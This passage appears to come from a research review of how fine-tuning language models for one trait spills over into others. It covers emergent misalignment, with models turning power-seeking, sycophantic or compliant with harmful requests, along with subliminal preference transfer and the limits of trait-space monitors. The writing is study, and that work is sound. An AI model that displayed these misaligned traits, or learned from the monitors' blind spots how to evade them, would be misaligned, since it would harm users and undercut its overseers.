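In-context learning predicted spillover well for the base model (0.67) but poorly for Qwen3.5-9B (0.16). The figure for system prompts covers only two models because the base model does not take them.

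None of these forecasts uses a measured cosine. One of the theories given to Claude, called "representation geometry", was that traits are directions in activation space and that spillover is proportional to their alignment. But Claude had no access to activations and could not run code. It made a single forecast for all three models from the trait definitions, questions, prompts and rubrics. The forecast's score, somewhere between 0.21 and 0.35, measures how well a language model can guess which traits go together. It is not evidence for or against cosines between real trait directions as a predictor of spillover.

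Claude also produced the forecast based on human psychology. It rated each trait on six factors, such as empathy and rule-following, and predicted spillover mainly from the cosine between two traits' ratings. The forecast was poor for cooperation. Cooperative people tend to be kind, but fine-tuning the models for cooperation made them less agreeable and more punitive.

Fine-tuning other models gives the best forecast of spillover, which may be because the models organise traits similarly. However, all three models trained on the same answers, so they could have picked up the same unintended traits from the text. Hunter and colleagues filtered out questions whose answers differed on several unintended traits, but they acknowledge that no answer shows only one trait.

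In an earlier experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers that three other models had written without instructions to show any trait. Llama's traits tended to move toward those of the model that wrote the answers. Across traits, the correlation between Llama's changes and that model's initial difference from Llama was 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini. For Nemotron it was 0.38, no better than chance. The tendencies of the model that wrote the training data can therefore cause spillover that the cosines between the trained model's own directions would not reveal.

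### Why drift can flatter a weak predictor

Drift is the change in a model's traits that training causes regardless of which trait it targets. To forecast how training for trait A would affect trait B, Hunter and colleagues averaged the effects on B of training for all the other traits. This forecast uses no information about A, but it predicted spillover as well as system prompts did.

On average, fine-tuning lowered Qwen3.5-9B's concern for the user by 0.99, and raised claims of sentience by 0.72 and compliance with harmful requests by 0.56. Across the 24 traits, the average changes correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base version and Qwen3.5-9B. A plausible explanation is that almost any further training partly undoes the training that turned the base model into an assistant.

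The average over other targets also includes some real spillover, since several of the 24 traits are closely related. Fine-tuning on neutral answers measures drift more cleanly. It moved Qwen3.5-9B's traits about half as much as typical spillover did and was a weaker predictor (0.34).

A poor predictor can correlate well with spillover when traits drift, meaning that some rise and others fall whichever trait is targeted. Suppose that drift accounts for half of the variance in a spillover matrix, through differences between column averages. A forecast consisting only of those averages would have a correlation of √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with the spillovers, even though it would be the same for every edit. Claude made one of its best forecasts when it was instructed to expect broad, nonspecific spillover.

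If the direction for compliance overlaps with most other trait directions, and almost any fine-tuning makes the model more compliant, cosines will correlate with spillover even if overlap has no effect on it. Such drift can also hide a real relationship by adding variation that cosines do not explain.

To separate the two, researchers can fit the following equation for each model:

S(A → B) = μ + r_A + c_B + e_AB

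Here μ is the overall average, r_A is the general effect of training for A on other traits, c_B is the drift of trait B, and the remainder e_AB is the part specific to the pair. Fitting the same equation to the cosines and correlating the two sets of remainders shows whether overlap predicts anything beyond drift. In a complete table, each remainder equals the cell minus its row mean and column mean, plus the overall mean, a calculation called double-centring. Without the diagonal, each row lacks a different column, so least squares is a better way to estimate the terms. For 24 traits, the fit estimates 47 parameters from 552 cells, which leaves 505 degrees of freedom.

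Subtracting the effect of neutral training is another option, but it takes several control runs. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks models' preferences for particular animals during training on data that favoured none of them. The preferences still shifted, in no consistent direction. Preferences that were stronger before training fluctuated more, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings, although probabilities close to zero have less room to fluctuate.

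### Directions left by fine-tuning

In an appendix, Hunter and colleagues compare the directions in which fine-tuning moved the activations of Qwen3-8B-Base, using an earlier set of 24 traits. Each trait's direction is the fine-tuned model's average layer-31 activation on 50 neutral prompts minus the original model's average on the same prompts.

All 276 cosines between these shifts were positive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84. The shifts shared an axis that made up about 52% of each one's length, which alone would give any two of them a cosine of about 0.27. After removing this axis, Hunter and colleagues compared pairs of traits that their behavioural results suggested were opposites, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources. The shifts for these pairs were no more opposed than those for random pairs (p = 0.68).

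The shared axis may partly reflect the choice of a base model, since learning to write like an assistant would move its activations in much the same way whichever trait the answers showed. Neutral prompts may also bring out too little of a trait to reveal opposition. These shifts exist only after training, so their cosines could not have been used to predict spillover. The result counts against the idea that fine-tuning moves a model along separate trait directions, but it does not test whether the original trait directions predict spillover.

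Similarity between whole activations is even less informative. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), the cosine similarity between activations before and after training was above 0.96, but the cosine similarity between their sparse-autoencoder latents fell as low as 0.557.

### Behavioural factors and asymmetry

The behavioural results have a clearer structure. Hunter and colleagues treated every successfully edited version of a model as an individual and ran a factor analysis on 19 of the traits. They first subtracted each elicitation method's average spillover, so drift common to all targets does not explain the results. Three factors account for about half of the variance:

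| Factor | Traits that rise together | Traits that fall when the others rise |
|---|---|---|
| Self-aggrandisement | Narcissism, claiming superintelligence, risk affinity, power-seeking, sycophancy | |
| Care | Agreeableness, caring about the user, caring about animals | Punitiveness, spitefulness, neuroticism |
| Principle | Honesty-humility, cooperation, rule-based ethics | |

The factor names are shorthand for the traits in each row. The factors were nearly the same in all three models. The cosine between each model's loadings and the average of the other two was at least 0.92, compared with a 95th percentile of 0.58 for shuffled data. There were too few fine-tuning runs to support more than one or two factors on their own.

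These factors align poorly with the fine-tuning directions. In the earlier experiment, only one of the six behavioural factors, empathy, matched an axis of variation in the activations better than chance.

Spillover from supervised fine-tuning was also strongly asymmetric. For example, training for honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism lowered honesty-humility by only 0.08. Across pairs, the effect of B on A predicted the effect of A on B at only 0.18. For reinforcement learning, the figure was 0.56. (In some cases with negative spillover, the forecast used the reversed effect of training against B instead.)

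This limits any predictor that gives both directions the same value, as the cosine does. The best such predictor is the average of the two spillovers. If they correlate at r, the average correlates with each of them at

√((1 + r) / 2)

This gives a ceiling of about 0.77 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.88 for reinforcement learning. Both figures are approximate because the study used rank correlations and left out some uninformative cells. The ceiling is still above every forecast in the table, so asymmetry alone does not prevent cosines from being useful.

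Drift probably causes some of the asymmetry. If all training makes the model care less about users, training for power-seeking will reduce care even when training for care has no effect on power-seeking. Subtracting row and column averages would show how symmetric the remaining spillover is. Reinforcement learning may produce more symmetric spillover partly because the model learns from its own answers rather than imitating another writer's habits, but Hunter and colleagues did not test this.

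### Geometric accounts of emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the most studied case of spillover from fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues traced it to persona latents. Other researchers look for a direction or subspace that many kinds of bad training data affect.

Separate training runs on different harmful datasets change models in similar ways. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports high cosines between the weight changes that different harmful datasets cause. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. Of the five attention heads that contributed most to a misalignment direction in each model, three were the same in all models. Restoring the original output of the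 five heads cut misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model and from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether the direction existed before training, which a common result does not show. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf summarised these differences as a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains. The subspaces for two domains overlapped by 51% on average, compared with 0.08% for random subspaces.

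Nadaf then removed this persona subspace from the activations throughout training on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the subspace's direction to the model before this training produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. The subspace overlapped with the Assistant Axis, but removing the shared part did not change the result of the training experiment.

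This is strong evidence that the subspace matters for misalignment, but weaker evidence that overlap causes spillover. The model also stopped learning the bad advice itself, and its score for the trained behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. An intervention that blocks the intended effect gives little evidence about which side effects would remain without the overlap. The random subspace may also have been a weak control, because it may have carried less of the activation.

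Removing the subspace from the weight gradient instead of the activations had no effect (26.6% misaligned answers, compared with 26.7%), so a developer can't assume that making weight updates orthogonal to an unwanted trait will prevent that trait from changing.

Forecasts of emergent misalignment have the same problem with drift. Nadaf calculated how the first training step would change the probability of misaligned answers to various questions. The calculated changes correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes after further training, but mostly because the probability shifts easily for some questions with any training. The first step on ordinary chat data pointed toward misaligned answers (cosine 0.0233) more than the first step on insecure code did (0.0192).

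In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They extracted directions for seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking, and recorded how far training moved the activations along each. One axis explained 78.6% of the variation between runs. One end of it corresponded to less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. The axis remained dominant after they corrected for overlap between the seven directions. In the Llama and Gemma models, training on school mathematics moved the activations in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but not as far.

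Distance along the main axis was not enough to identify dangerous training. Two Llama models had moved equally far, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. A monitor that used all seven measurements missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints in unfamiliar datasets and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones. The monitor detects misalignment during training, which is easier than predicting it from the directions beforehand. Nghiem and colleagues also mention a 2026 study by Minegishi and others on how emergent misalignment relates to feature superposition. That study examines individual features instead of whole traits.

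Spillover also depends on which solution training finds. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) showed that a model can learn bad advice in one domain without becoming generally misaligned, but this required an added penalty for changing its answers elsewhere. The generally misaligned solution had a lower training loss and was more robust to perturbations, which may explain why ordinary training favours it. Training the same trait can therefore cause very different spillover depending on the training objective, even though the cosines between trait directions in the original model are the same.

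### Adapters trained for separate control

Some researchers design the training to limit spillover. *Personality Vector* (2025) fine-tunes a model for each Big Five trait and subtracts the original weights, producing a weight vector that developers can scale and add to other models. *Persona Cartography* (2026) instead trains low-rank adapters, which are small sets of additional weights, to raise or lower individual traits.

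The written description for each adapter specified a high or low level of one trait and no change in the other four. A teacher model wrote both the preferred and rejected answers, which gave cleaner control than taking the rejected answers from the model being trained. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all ten adapters changed their own trait more than the others, but they were not fully independent. Even a control adapter, whose description specified no change in any of the five traits, had side effects. When a user wrongly objected to an answer, it changed how often Llama apologised almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did.

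In weight space, adapters that raised a trait pointed away from those that lowered it, whereas the fine-tuning shifts in Qwen3-8B-Base all pointed partly the same way. The draft on 134 traits suggests an explanation. Adapters for opposite traits had an average cosine of −0.08 after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and +0.12 after a second stage in which the model imitated its own in-character writing. Training on pairs cancels whatever both answers have in common, much as contrastive extraction does, while imitation also teaches the common style.

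The same draft gives the most encouraging evidence that geometry measured before training is informative. The cosines between traits in prompted activations correlated at 0.70 with the cosines between adapters, after correction for what all traits shared. But overlapping adapters don't necessarily have overlapping effects on behaviour. When *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* combined several adapters, their combined effect typically differed from the sum of their separate effects by about half of that sum.

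### A direct test with colours and cities

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* directly tests whether measured cosines predict spillover from training, but only for preferences for colours, cities, animals and trees. A prompt tells a teacher model to love something, such as emerald. The teacher writes lists of numbers, and a copy of the same model, the student, trains on them. Although the lists never mention colours, the student often becomes more likely to name emerald or a related colour as its favourite.

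For each of 30 teacher preferences in a category, the researchers measured the change in the student's log-probability of naming each of the 30 options. They compared this table with cosines in the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct between the teacher's direction (the activation change from its prompt) and a vector optimised to produce each answer. After double-centring both tables, the correlations were:

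| Training data | Colours | Cities | Animals | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists written by the teacher | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| The teacher's probabilities for each number | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| The teacher's probabilities for 100 arbitrary tokens | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

Geometry therefore predicted between 8% and 66% of the variance, and drift common to a whole row or column can't explain this result. The tables include the 30 cells where the teacher's preference and the answer are the same, but these probably matter little. For colours, leaving them out reduced the correlation for a similar predictor from 0.80 to 0.74.

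That predictor was the effect of steering the untrained model along the teacher's direction. It did about as well as the cosine, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.81. So a spillover matrix measured by steering can help predict spillover from training, at least for simple preferences.

The cosine in this test has a better chance of predicting spillover than the usual cosine between two trait directions. Optimising a vector to produce an answer brings it closer to the read-out direction. Many of the options are also near-synonyms, such as crimson and scarlet, and it is easier to predict that training for one will affect the other than to predict how training for cooperation will affect punitiveness.

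Even here, cosines did not predict the size of the effects. Multiplying the intended effect by a cosine can never give a side effect larger than the intended one, but in 75% of cases some other option gained more than the one the teacher preferred. After training on lists from a teacher that preferred vermilion, the log-probability of "red" rose by 10.89 and "vermilion" by only 0.16.

The amount of training also mattered. After 43 steps, nearly all the colour students had changed in the same way, mainly by naming blue less often, and differences between them developed later. The correlation between steering effects and transfer, excluding the same-colour cells, rose from 0.15 at the early checkpoints to 0.74 at the end of training. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen models for only about seven steps, on 50 answers in batches of eight. Such short training may be one reason drift predicted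 so much of their spillover, although step counts are not directly comparable between studies with different data and settings.

For personality and values, no published study seems to have tested whether cosines between trait directions, measured before training, predict a full matrix of training spillovers. Such a test would take little extra work, because Hunter and colleagues have released their code and data, including the spillovers, and their method already pairs prompts for the high and low end of each trait. Someone could use those prompts to extract 24 directions from each model before training, double-centre the cosines and the spillovers, and correlate the residuals.
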